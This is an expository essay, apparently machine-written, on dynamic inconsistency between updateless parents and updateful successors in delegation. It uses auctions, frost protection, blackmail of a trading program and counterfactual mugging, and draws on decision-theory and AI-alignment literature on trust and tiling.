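# Updateless parents and updateful successors: dynamic inconsistency in delegation

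## What do the parent and the successor each maximize?

In delegation, a parent designs, appoints or modifies another agent, its successor, which acts later and usually with evidence the parent lacked. The parent may be a person who hires a manager, an engineer who writes a program, or a program that rewrites its own code. It can judge a complete plan for the successor before anyone has observed anything. The successor, as decision theorists usually describe it, waits for its observation, updates its probabilities and then does whatever looks best. The two procedures usually lead to the same actions, but sometimes the parent wants the successor to do something that the successor, when it is time to act, sees good reason to refuse.

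### Two criteria

Suppose a museum director sends a buyer to an auction where a painting will sell for $50,000. The painting is worth $100,000 to the museum if it is genuine and nothing if it is a forgery. The director thinks it is 40% likely to be genuine. The buyer will get to inspect the signature, which looks right on 90% of genuine paintings and 20% of forgeries.

The look of the signature is the observation, and buying or not buying is the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the successor might make. The prior is the set of probabilities the agents hold before the observation, here 40% that the painting is genuine. Conditioning the prior on the observation gives the posterior, which is 75% if the signature looks right and about 8% if it looks wrong.

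Decision theorists compare options under uncertainty by giving each possible outcome a number, its utility, and averaging these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines expected utility as this average. The usual defence of maximizing it is a theorem, presented in *Math for AI safety* (2026), that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. In the auction, utility can be money. With two observations and two actions there are four policies, and the director can work out the expected gain from each before the sale.

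| Policy | Expected gain by the prior |
|---|---|
| Buy whatever the signature looks like | −$10,000 |
| Never buy | $0 |
| Buy only if the signature looks right | +$12,000 |
| Buy only if the signature looks wrong | −$22,000 |

The buyer instead calculates the expected gain from buying after seeing the signature. If the signature looks right, the expected gain is $25,000, so the buyer bids. If it looks wrong, buying has an expected loss of about $42,000, so the buyer goes home. The director's best policy prescribes the same actions, although the buyer chose them without comparing policies.

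In general notation, let u be utility, o an observation, a an action and π a policy. The two criteria are then:

Parent, before any observation: choose the policy π with the highest E[u | π].

Successor, after observing o: choose the action a with the highest E[u | o, a].

The parent calculates its expectation using the prior, while the successor uses the prior updated on o. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares these two methods and says that they are often equivalent. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI.

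Both criteria can use the same utility function and the same prior. In the example, the buyer wants what the director wants, and the director would also arrive at 75% on seeing the signature. The criteria can conflict even when the successor is loyal and makes no mistake, because they weight situations differently. The parent adds up results over every observation the successor might make, weighting each by its prior probability, while the successor gives no weight to situations that its observation has ruled out.

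Philosophers and economists call a judgement ex ante if it is made before the observation and ex post if it is made after. The ex ante standpoint does not require an actual parent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe it in terms of what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point.

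### Payoffs that depend on the policy

The parent's quantity splits into one term for each observation:

E[u | π] = Σ P(o | π) · E[u | o, π]

Each term multiplies the probability of an observation by the expected utility in that situation. In the auction, what the buyer plans to do if the signature looks bad doesn't affect how often signatures look good or what the museum gains when they do. The payoff is policy-dependent when what the agent gets in one situation depends on what it would do in another. For example, a donor might reward the museum after a good-looking signature only if the buyer would also have bought after a bad-looking one.

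Such a donor needs a way to know what the buyer would have done, so the literature often uses predictors, which are beings or processes that treat an agent according to a forecast of its conduct. Cooper and colleagues use a broader category, "dependants", for any part of the environment whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. The link may be a prediction or just similarity, as with a twin who reasons the same way.

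Soares and Fallenstein give an example with blackmail. A researcher has obtained the source code of a wealthy stock-trading program and can predict perfectly what it would do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when quite sure that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, refusing is the better policy for the program, because the researcher will foresee the refusal and not release the virus, so the program will lose nothing. A policy of paying costs it $100 million. But a program that sees the virus already at work, and treats its release as settled, will pay because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million.

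The program calculates correctly at both stages, and its only goal throughout is money. But it got the virus because it was ready to pay.

### Updateful and updateless agents

An updateful agent follows the successor's criterion above, choosing the action with the highest expected utility under probabilities it has updated on its observations. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and responds to each observation as that policy prescribes. It applies the parent's criterion even when it is facing the virus itself.

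Despite the name, an updateless buyer still looks at the signature and walks away from a bad one, because the best policy prescribes different actions for different signatures. The agent uses the observation to determine which action the policy prescribes, but not to reweigh the situations when deciding which policy is best. Wei Dai proposed the best-known theory of this kind, updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory inputs, and must choose a string to output. An observation is then an input to the algorithm, so it is natural to evaluate mappings from inputs to outputs.

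An agent that selects policies can always behave as an updateful agent would, since "update, then maximize" is itself a policy, but an updateful agent cannot always behave as the best policy requires. Soares and Fallenstein count this asymmetry in favour of the updateless agent. It means the updateless agent scores higher by the prior, but it leaves open whether the prior is still the right standard for an agent that has since learned something.

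Most of the philosophical literature instead distinguishes agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT) from those that follow causal decision theory (CDT). A standard example of the difference is the smoking lesion, a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself is harmless and pleasant.

EDT rates an act by its expected utility conditional on the agent performing it. Sjölander (2026) writes this as E(U | A = a) in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. In the smoking lesion problem, on the simplest analysis, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

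CDT rates an act by the expected utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a without changing its causes. Sjölander writes this as E(U(a)). In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent smokes because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

CDT and EDT are both updateful in their standard forms, since each looks for the best action given the observation, as Soares and Fallenstein note. They disagree about how an act bears on its outcomes. Whether to be updateless is a separate question, about which probabilities to use and whether to evaluate acts or policies. The answers can therefore be combined, and Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT that refuses the blackmailer, whereas standard CDT pays. Yet a standard CDT agent asked to choose a program to face the blackmailer picks one that will refuse.

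The parent's criterion also requires reading "given π" either causally or evidentially, and the choice can matter. Cooper and colleagues adopt the evidential reading and warn that a causal parent's preferred policy may depend on when the parent chooses and how the predictor forms its forecast.

### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent that would build a refuser and then pays is dynamically inconsistent. The term covers any conflict in which the plan that is best ex ante differs from the one the agent later wants to carry out. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who resolves on Tuesday not to drink Wednesday's whisky before the weekend, however tempting it becomes, and then drinks it on Wednesday. The conflict has to concern the same choice. Someone who doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday is not inconsistent, because the first preference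 was only about swimming on Tuesday. The museum's buyer, who hopes in the morning to make a purchase and declines in the afternoon, is also consistent, because the morning's plan was already to decline if the signature was bad.

Lotito, an economist at Turin, traces the idea of dynamic inconsistency to a 1956 article by Strotz about a consumer who plans future consumption to maximize utility as judged in the present. The standard explanations attribute the inconsistency to a peculiarity in the agent's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), people discount future rewards in a way that can make them prefer a small, imminent reward to a larger, later one, even if they preferred the larger one when both were distant. For example, a worker sincerely plans to save for retirement but spends each contribution when it comes due. Other agents run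 into trouble because their preferences, though unchanging, are circular, such as preferring job A to job B, B to C, and C to A.

Neither diagnosis fits the blackmailed program. Its preferences are stable and form a coherent ranking, and it does not discount the future. The LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* makes the same point about CDT and EDT in general: fixing how an agent discounts future rewards removes one source of inconsistency but leaves another. The remaining inconsistency appears in puzzles such as counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks an agent for money after the agent has lost a coin toss. The agent's information changes between the two stages, and so do the situations it counts as still open.

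### Trust between a parent and its successor

A parent that foresees a conflict of this kind has a motive to interfere. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another when it does not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The paper adds that a claim of trust only makes sense relative to a specific set of possible modifications. For example, a director who can only keep or dismiss the buyer may be content to keep them, but may want to modify the same buyer if given the power to dictate the response to one particular signature.

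This sense of trust is narrower than the ordinary one. A parent can trust a mediocre successor if no available change would improve it. It can also distrust a brilliant and honest successor that would respond to even one situation differently from how the parent would have ordered.

Demski and colleagues apply their definition of trust to agent-moments, where an agent-moment is an agent at the instant of a single decision. An agent in the everyday sense is a collection of these moments. The definition does not require the two parties to be different individuals, so it can apply to a person who makes a resolution on Tuesday and the same person on Wednesday, just as it can to a designer and a machine. In both cases an earlier decision-maker, with its own information, may be able to constrain a later one. If earlier moments do not want to change certain properties in later ones, the properties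 persist, and researchers say that they "tile". Demski and colleagues use the same relation for humans who trust an AI system, and for an AI system that is content to leave humans to their own decisions.

### Approving a way of deciding

So far the parent has been able to list every policy and pick the best, but this is rarely feasible. With two actions and twenty possible observations there are more than a million policies, and a useful successor will face far more than twenty possible observations. Often the parent builds a successor because it cannot work out the right actions itself.

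Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known this, but they were confident that it would play well. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, attributes that confidence to their understanding of how the machine searched through possible continuations, which gave them good grounds to believe that it was working effectively towards a win. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a person could in principle carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict every move. This is true, but that person would be repeating the machine's work, and a parent who has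 to do that gains little by delegating.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a requirement that any proof that an agent's properties tile must allow for a parent that cannot predict what its successor will do. Demski and colleagues adopt the requirement and call it the Vingean principle. Under it, the parent has to approve the successor's way of deciding based on that method's general properties. The two criteria, as they stand, fit badly with this principle. Fallenstein and Soares argued in a report on self-improving agents, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that expected utility maximization fails to reflect it. An ideal maximizer knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so if it is told that its successor will choose rationally and what situation the successor will face, it can deduce the successor's choice.

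The standard puzzle cases avoid this difficulty because they are so small. A parent that expects blackmail has only two policies to compare, and it can predict that an updateful successor would pay, so its objection does not rest on uncertainty about what the successor will do. With a successor as complicated as Deep Blue, the parent has to judge the general rule of updating on the evidence and then maximizing, without a list of the acts that the rule will produce.

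## Why does a parent usually gain by letting its successor update?

A parent can approve its successor's decision rule without a list of the acts the rule will produce. In ordinary situations, a short proof shows that no policy does better, judged by the parent's own prior, than updating on the observation and then maximizing expected utility. The proof makes two assumptions about the situation, and the blackmailed program does badly because one of them is false in its case.

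### The agreement result

Let a state, s, be a description of everything that matters to the outcome apart from the successor's act, such as whether the painting is genuine. The assumptions are:

1. Utility depends only on the state and the act the successor takes, so it has the form u(s, a).
2. The joint probability of a state and an observation, P(s, o), is the same whatever policy the successor follows.

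A successor with policy π responds to observation o with the act π(o). By the prior, the expected utility of the policy is

E[u | π] = Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) · u(s, π(o))

and since P(s, o) equals P(o) · P(s | o), this is the same as

E[u | π] = Σₒ P(o) · [ Σₛ P(s | o) · u(s, π(o)) ]

The expression in brackets is the expected utility of the act π(o), calculated with probabilities updated on o. Each term in the sum depends only on the policy's response to that term's observation, so the parent gets the largest possible sum by making each bracket as large as possible. An updateful successor does this for whichever observation it makes. A policy that prescribes a worse act after o reduces the sum by P(o) times the shortfall in that bracket, so it does worse overall unless P(o) is zero.

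The first assumption lets the term for o leave out what the successor would do elsewhere. The donor who rewards the museum for what its buyer would have done breaks this assumption. The second assumption keeps the weights P(o) fixed while the parent compares policies. Blackmail breaks it, because a program that would pay is more likely to see the virus. Which assumption a case breaks depends partly on what counts as part of the state. If the donor's decision counts, the donor breaks the second assumption instead.

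The proof also assumes that parent and successor share a prior and a utility function, that the parent can combine any response to one observation with any response to another, and that preferences follow expected utility. Economists also study people who dislike betting on unknown probabilities and whose choices no single prior can explain. According to Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, such preferences must violate either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, which here means that choices after an observation ignore what would have happened under a different one. Expected utility with Bayesian updating is compatible with both.

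The proof doesn't identify the best act after any particular observation, so a parent can accept "update, then maximize" without knowing what it will lead to. The Vingean principle calls for this kind of approval, although the proof still assumes a successor that calculates perfectly. The parent also need not be a thinking being. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* applies the same result to natural selection acting on an organism's policy for responding to signals from its environment. The policy with the highest expected reproductive output picks, for each signal, an act with the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it had beliefs and updated them.

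Wei Dai titled a 2009 post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*. The proof above answers both parts of that question, since updating is the best policy when the two assumptions hold, but sometimes they don't. The updateless definition of the best agent "may seem trivial", according to LessWrong, and in cases like the auction it makes no difference to what the agent does.

### What an observation is worth

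Suppose a vineyard owner employs a night manager. Frost comes on 40% of nights. Running the heaters costs $3,000 and protects the vines completely. Frost on unheated vines destroys $12,000 worth of grapes. Each evening the manager reads a gauge that gives a warning before 75% of frosts and a false warning on one in six mild nights.

| Policy | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|
| Heat every night | $3,000 |
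| Never heat | $4,800 |
| Heat only after a warning | $2,400 |
| Heat only when there is no warning | $5,400 |

Without the gauge, the owner's best choice is a standing order to heat every night. A manager who updates puts the probability of frost at 75% after a warning. Leaving the heaters off would then cost $9,000 on average, so the manager turns them on. With no warning, the probability falls to about 17% and the expected loss is $2,000, so the manager leaves them off. This policy, the third in the table, saves the owner $600 a night compared with the standing order.

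All the saving comes from the 60% of nights without a warning, when the manager spends $1,000 less on average than under the standing order. After a warning, the manager does what the owner would have ordered anyway.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved the general result in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes it, a coherent agent in L. J. Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Under the two assumptions, this amounts to the inequality

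Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[u | o, a] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(o) · E[u | o, a]

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing one act in advance. Someone who looks first can still choose the same act whatever they observe, so their best policy cannot do worse than choosing in advance. The two sides are equal when a single act is best after every possible observation. For example, a gauge so poor that the manager would heat the vines whatever it showed would be worth nothing, but it would do no harm. The result assumes that the observation is free. If the gauge cost more than $600 a night to rent, the owner would do better with the standing order.

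Torsell finds forerunners of Good's idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, which asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain and who revise their beliefs by a rule due to Richard Jeffrey. For example, a manager who glimpses the gauge through fog might become 80% confident that it shows a warning. Jeffrey's rule averages the two updated probabilities of frost, 75% and 17%, with weights of 80% and 20%, which gives about 63%.

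### Reflection and its exceptions

The owner's prior is also the average of what the manager may come to believe: 75% on 40% of nights and about 17% on the rest, which comes to 40%. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's beliefs should stand in this relation to that person's own future beliefs. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle, called Reflection, as

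Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is the person's current credence, or degree of belief, and Cr₁ is their later credence. On the supposition that they will later believe A to degree r, they should believe it to degree r now. Someone who satisfies Reflection treats their future self as an expert.

A parent that expects its successor to condition the shared prior on true evidence will normally satisfy the same principle towards the successor. But in many cases nobody should satisfy it. Briggs recounts David Christensen's example of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ should not now become 99% confident that they will be able to fly. In William Talbott's example, a diner is eating spaghetti and knows they will soon forget the meal. Later, remembering only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten, the diner will assign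 a 10% probability to having eaten it that night. This gives them no reason to doubt now that they are eating spaghetti. Briggs adds the example of an agnostic student who would probably become a theist under the influence of the teachers at a certain university. The student shouldn't treat enrolling there as evidence that God exists.

Briggs's Qualified Reflection requires an agent to obey the principle only if it is certain that it will condition on true evidence in the future. This exempts the drug-taker, who won't be conditioning, and the diner, who will have lost evidence. The qualified principle follows from the probability calculus under some idealizing assumptions, including that the agent knows its own credences and that the possible bodies of evidence don't overlap. Because hardly anyone can be certain of their future reasoning, Briggs also derives Distorted Reflection, under which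 an agent that is nearly certain should come close to obeying the original principle.

Van Fraassen had defended the unqualified principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who violates a rule can be led into bets that together lose money whatever happens. The drug-taker can be led into such bets. Suppose they now think there is a 1% chance that they can fly, and they sell, for one cent, a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly. After taking LSQ, they buy the ticket back for 99 cents, so they lose 98 cents whether or not they can fly.

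Christensen concluded that Dutch book arguments fail when the bets come at different times, because a person's beliefs on Monday need not agree with their beliefs on Friday any more than with a stranger's. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since nobody could plan without some coherence between their earlier and later selves. On Briggs's account, a Dutch book can expose either incoherence or self-doubt. Planning to update by some rule other than conditioning is incoherent, but expecting that one may fail to condition is self-doubt, which is sometimes justified. The same distinction applies to delegation. A parent whose successor is about to take LSQ has good reason to take decisions away from it, but only because the successor will form its beliefs badly. The parent would not have this reason if the successor updated properly.

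### Letting an expert choose

So far the successor's probabilities have been the parent's own prior updated on an observation. Often a parent appoints someone whose opinions have another source, such as greater skill. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) examine what it takes to defer to such an expert, and they find Reflection too strong even when nobody has taken a drug. An expert may be modest, meaning unsure that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Reflection requires the person deferring to match the expert's opinions on the supposition that the expert holds them. But on that supposition the person is certain that those opinions are the expert's, while a modest expert who holds them is not, so the two cannot match.

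Dorst and colleagues propose a different test, which they call Value. A person defers to an expert's opinions if, for every set of options, the person expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by picking any one option themselves.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, applied here to the vineyard, the owner thinks frost and a mild night equally likely. The owner also knows that the manager will be 90% confident of frost if it is coming and 80% confident of a mild night otherwise. Either way the manager will be closer to the truth than the owner, so the owner should let the manager make any decision that depends on the weather. Reflection still fails, because the owner could be certain of frost on hearing that the manager is 90% confident of it.

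Suppose instead that the manager will be 80% confident of whichever outcome is false. Offered a $1 bet at even odds on either outcome, this manager always picks the losing side, while the owner would expect to break even by choosing alone. Value rules out deferring to such a manager, but New Reflection, a popular repair of Reflection, does not. Under New Reflection, people should adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinions were, and both managers pass that test.

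Value is awkward to check directly, since it covers every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust:

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

X can be any uncertain quantity, such as the payoff of an act, and the outer expectation uses the deferring person's probabilities. One half of the proof is simple. Suppose the condition fails for some X and t, so that X is worth less than t on average when the expert's estimate is t or more. An expert offered a choice between X and a sure payment very slightly below t will take X exactly when the estimate is t or more, and will do worse on average than someone who always takes the sure payment.

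A person can trust an expert's probabilities for single propositions, even conditional probabilities, and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide. Dorst had conjectured that such trust was enough to rule this out. The 2021 paper refutes the conjecture with a case of three states, to which the person gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert meets the condition for trust on single propositions, but in every state the expert's probabilities give the bet a positive expected value, so the expert always takes it. By the person's own probabilities, the bet loses 0.26 on average.

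Value is still a limited kind of trust, in Demski and colleagues' sense of the word, because it compares the expert only with choices fixed in advance. The owner may prefer the modest manager to any standing order and yet want to adjust the manager's responses. For example, suppose a side bet wins $1 if frost comes and loses $12 if it doesn't. When the manager is 90% confident of frost, it expects to lose 30 cents and declines. The owner knows that the manager reaches 90% only when frost is coming, so the owner would like it to accept.

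*Local Trust*, a LessWrong post on the same theory, makes a similar point about a somewhat overconfident weather forecaster, Alice. When a listener hears Alice forecast 75%, the listener's best estimate is 70%, and acting on that estimate is better than copying Alice. But a listener who must decide whether to delegate before hearing the forecast does at least as well by letting Alice choose, whatever the payoffs. Parents are usually in this latter position because they must set the successor's powers before it has anything to report.

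These theorems make the same two assumptions as the agreement result. Dorst and colleagues assume that an option assigns a utility to each state and that the probabilities of the states do not depend on how the expert chooses. A parent could therefore accept every probability the blackmailed program reports and still not want it to decide whether to pay.

### An estimate that ignores the evidence

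Updating makes the blackmailed program pay, but a successor that sticks to the prior can also go wrong, even when there is no predictor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, contains an example. An act pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. One agent, the proposer, has seen the coin. A second agent, the checker, has not seen it and approves any proposed act that it expects to pay more than $20. By the prior, the act is worth $30 on average (the draft has $25, a slip that doesn't affect the result), so the checker approves it. But the proposer suggests the act only when the coin has landed tails, so every act that the checker approves pays $10.

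The checker's estimate would be right if someone proposed the act regardless of how the coin landed. The draft's main results concern agents that reason by proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that one such agent can trust another by formally proving that the other's conclusions will be true. An estimate of expected value offers less security, because it can be correct on average but badly wrong on the occasions when someone relies on it.

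Suppose the pair collects a safe $20 whenever the act does not go ahead. Approving the act whenever the proposer suggests it then averages $15, less than the $20 from never acting. Acting only on heads would average $35. A checker that knew the proposer's habit could infer tails from the proposal, lower its estimate to $10 and refuse.

An updateless checker that knew the habit would also refuse, because by the prior, the policy of approving whatever the proposer suggests is worth $15 and the policy of refusing is worth $20. The original checker uses the prior to value the act alone, without considering when its approval would take effect. So ignoring evidence doesn't make a successor updateless or give its parent a reason to trust it.

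## Why does the parent want the successor to pay in counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which a parent and its successor disagree about a choice even though they share a prior and a utility function and the successor's beliefs are correct. Vladimir Nesov proposed it in March 2009 in the LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. In the thought experiment, the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the $100.

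### The two calculations

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected gain by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A parent that considers the game before the toss compares the figures in the last column and wants a successor that pays. If the parent values every dollar equally, it would spend up to $4,950 beforehand to change a successor that would refuse into one that would pay.

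An updateful successor decides after learning that the coin landed tails. Paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it refuses. It correctly believes that the coin landed tails and that Omega will never give it anything, and it values money exactly as much as its parent does.

CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, as Demski and colleagues note for a smaller version with stakes of $10 and $100. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes a gain nor provides evidence of one. Updateless decision theory (UDT) pays. Demski and colleagues compare it to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all the agent's possible selves and will take $100 from one self to give $10,000 to another, equally probable self.

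Nesov points out that an agent with advance notice could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. Refusing would then cost more than paying, so even an updateful agent would pay. But in Nesov's case the agent learns of the game only after the toss, too late to sign a contract. Nesov also stipulates that Omega will never return, and that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics posit. The agent therefore can't justify paying by appealing to future rounds or to a richer counterpart in another world.

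### Where the agreement result fails

Let π(request) be what the successor does when Omega asks for the money. The parent's expected utility is

E[u | π] = ½ · u(tails, π(request)) + ½ · u(heads, π(request))

In the agreement result, each term depended only on the response to its own observation. Here the response to the request for payment appears in both terms. If the coin lands heads, the successor has nothing to decide, but its payoff still depends on what it would have done on tails. This breaks the assumption that utility depends only on the state and the act the successor takes. The other assumption holds, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever the policy.

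An updateful successor maximizes only the tails term, so it refuses to pay. Refusing adds $50 to that term (half of $100) but removes $5,000 from the heads term. Demski and colleagues give a general condition under which an updateless agent will act as if it had updated: its choice in one situation must have a negligible effect on how likely the other situations are and on how well it does in them. Counterfactual mugging fails this condition because the choice changes the heads payoff by $10,000, although it doesn't affect the probabilities.

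The blackmailed program had an easier decision, since it would have lost nothing by having a policy of refusing. An agent with a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging loses $100 half the time, and Nesov designed the case with this loss in mind. In many puzzles about predictors, people can find the best policy by pretending that their choice changes the past. In counterfactual mugging, the choice that Nesov considers correct leaves the agent who makes it worse off.

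The same structure can arise without an announced offer or an all-knowing predictor, as in a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability, p, that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Suppose Bob knows how Alice plays. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but she loses $1 on each High card because Bob knows that every hidden card is High. Her average loss is then 50 cents, so someone choosing her policy in advance would tell her to hide every card. But once she holds a Low card, she could save 25 cents by showing it.

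### Imperfect predictors and biased coins

The parent's preference doesn't depend on perfect prediction. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. The expected gains are then:

Payer: ½ · q · $10,000 − ½ · $100

Refuser: ½ · (1 − q) · $10,000

Paying is better when q exceeds 0.505. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a successor that pays expects $4,450 and one that refuses expects $500, so the parent would spend up to $3,950 to get a successor that pays. A commenter on Nesov's post found the same 50.5% threshold for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. The thresholds match because the commenter also made the large sum 100 times the small one.

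Whether the parent wants the successor to pay depends on how well the predictor can tell payers from refusers. If 90% of people would refuse, a predictor that always forecasts refusal will be right 90% of the time, but payers will never get the prize. With Nesov's figures, paying is the better policy only if a payer's chance of being taken for a payer exceeds a refuser's by more than one percentage point. Another commenter considers an Omega that bases its forecast on a remark the agent posted online a month earlier, so what the agent does when asked makes no difference to the forecast. A parent facing this Omega would want a successor that promises in public to pay and then refuses.

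The coin can also be heavily biased. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy as long as the probability of heads is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. In the version with $10 and $100, Demski and colleagues calculate that the agent should pay unless the probability of the side on which Omega asks for money exceeds 10/11. (They also consider an agent that sees evidence about the bias, which raises further questions about trusting a successor's estimates.) For a coin that lands heads with probability h, a price c and a prize B, the general condition for paying is

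h · B · (2q − 1) > (1 − h) · c

### Nothing real to gain

Many readers of Nesov's post objected that the coin has already landed. One reader would have accepted the bet when the chances were 50–50 but, once they were 0 and 1, saw no reason to honour an agreement nobody had made. This correctly describes the successor's position, and the parent's calculation doesn't contradict it. While the coin could still land heads, the parent is choosing what the successor will do if it lands tails.

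One commenter in the thread argues for paying on the basis of regret. If the coin had landed heads and Omega had announced that it was withholding $10,000 because it foresaw a refusal, the agent would wish it were a payer. Another commenter shows that this argument also favors paying when paying loses money on average. Suppose Omega asks for $10,000 on tails and offers $100 on heads. A refuser that gets heads will still wish it were a payer, though under the prior the policy of paying loses $4,950 on average. The parent's case for paying therefore has to rest on the average over both outcomes.

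A commenter working on AI systems that can modify themselves replied differently, arguing that an agent that refuses in such cases would change itself into one that pays. This is convincing for future tosses, since before each toss even an updateful agent expects to gain from being one that pays. After the coin lands tails, though, an updateful agent has no motive to modify itself for the sake of that toss. Whether the agent's preference before the toss shows that refusing is irrational is a separate dispute.

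Other commenters deny that the agent knows how the coin landed. Omega might predict the agent by simulating it, and then a simulated agent hears the same request when the coin lands heads. Cooper and colleagues examine this idea for Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated will leave the small prize. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. If the agent is real, paying loses $100, and if it is simulated, paying earns the real agent $10,000. At even odds, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same value the parent calculates.

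Their model of a predictor that is 75% accurate can be adapted too. On heads, Omega simulates the agent half the time and otherwise decides at random whether to award the prize. An agent that hears the request should then assign a probability of one third to being simulated, which makes paying about $3,267 better in expectation than refusing. So an updateful agent can agree with its parent, provided it cares about the real agent's money and takes seriously that it might be a simulation. But Nesov suggests that Omega may not need a simulation, since it could be enough to check which decision theory the agent follows. Cooper and colleagues argue that an agent might reasonably identify with a prediction of itself even then. They also show that if a small change in policy can make the predictor's behaviour jump, there are cases in which no reasonable set of such beliefs makes CDT compatible with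 the best ex ante policy.

A later comment on Nesov's post describes a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other outcome. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. An agent that ignores what it would have done on the other outcome can therefore end up worse off however the coin lands. The variant gives less support to paying in the original case, where the agent pays on one outcome and can benefit only on the other.

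### Repeated offers

People find it easier to accept paying if Omega will come back and toss a new coin each time. A payer then gains $4,950 per round on average and soon has actual winnings to offset its losses. One commenter on Nesov's post would pay after tails only if the chance of another such offer were above about 2%, where the expected gain from being a payer next time equals the $100 paid now.

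Everyday analogies also tend to bring in repetition. In one from the thread, only two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and a friend spends $100 on one for an absent neighbour. The ticket loses and the friend asks for the money back. Most people would probably repay the friend, but they will see the friend again and may want similar favours. The friend also bought the ticket without predicting whether the neighbour would repay a loss.

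Repeating the offer doesn't always make an updateful agent pay. If both sides know which round will be the last, the agent will refuse in that round. Omega can predict this, so paying in the round before can't earn the agent a reputation that will help it later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, and the agent misses the whole series of prizes. Another commenter replied that real agents rarely know which round is the last. That helps in practice, but payment then depends on the agent's uncertainty about the future. Nesov's single offer is the clearer test because it removes any future benefit and leaves only the difference between judging before and after the toss.

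In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski describes a repeated version in which Omega returns every week but always refers to the original toss. On tails, Omega asks for $100 each week. On heads, it would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Judged by the prior, this is as good a bargain as the single offer, so UDT keeps paying forever. Over 50 years, the agent would pay about $260,000 on tails or receive about $26 million on heads. An updateful agent has no more reason to pay than in the one-shot case, because the coin will never be tossed again.

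Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth payment. In the discussion *In defense of open minded UDT*, a commenter answers that the example is just a single mugging with a recurring fee. Demski concedes that it mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

### Predictors that reward refusal

Another objection in the 2009 thread introduces No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. No-mega asks for nothing and offers no choice. If No-mega is as likely as Omega, a parent may have no reason to build a successor that pays.

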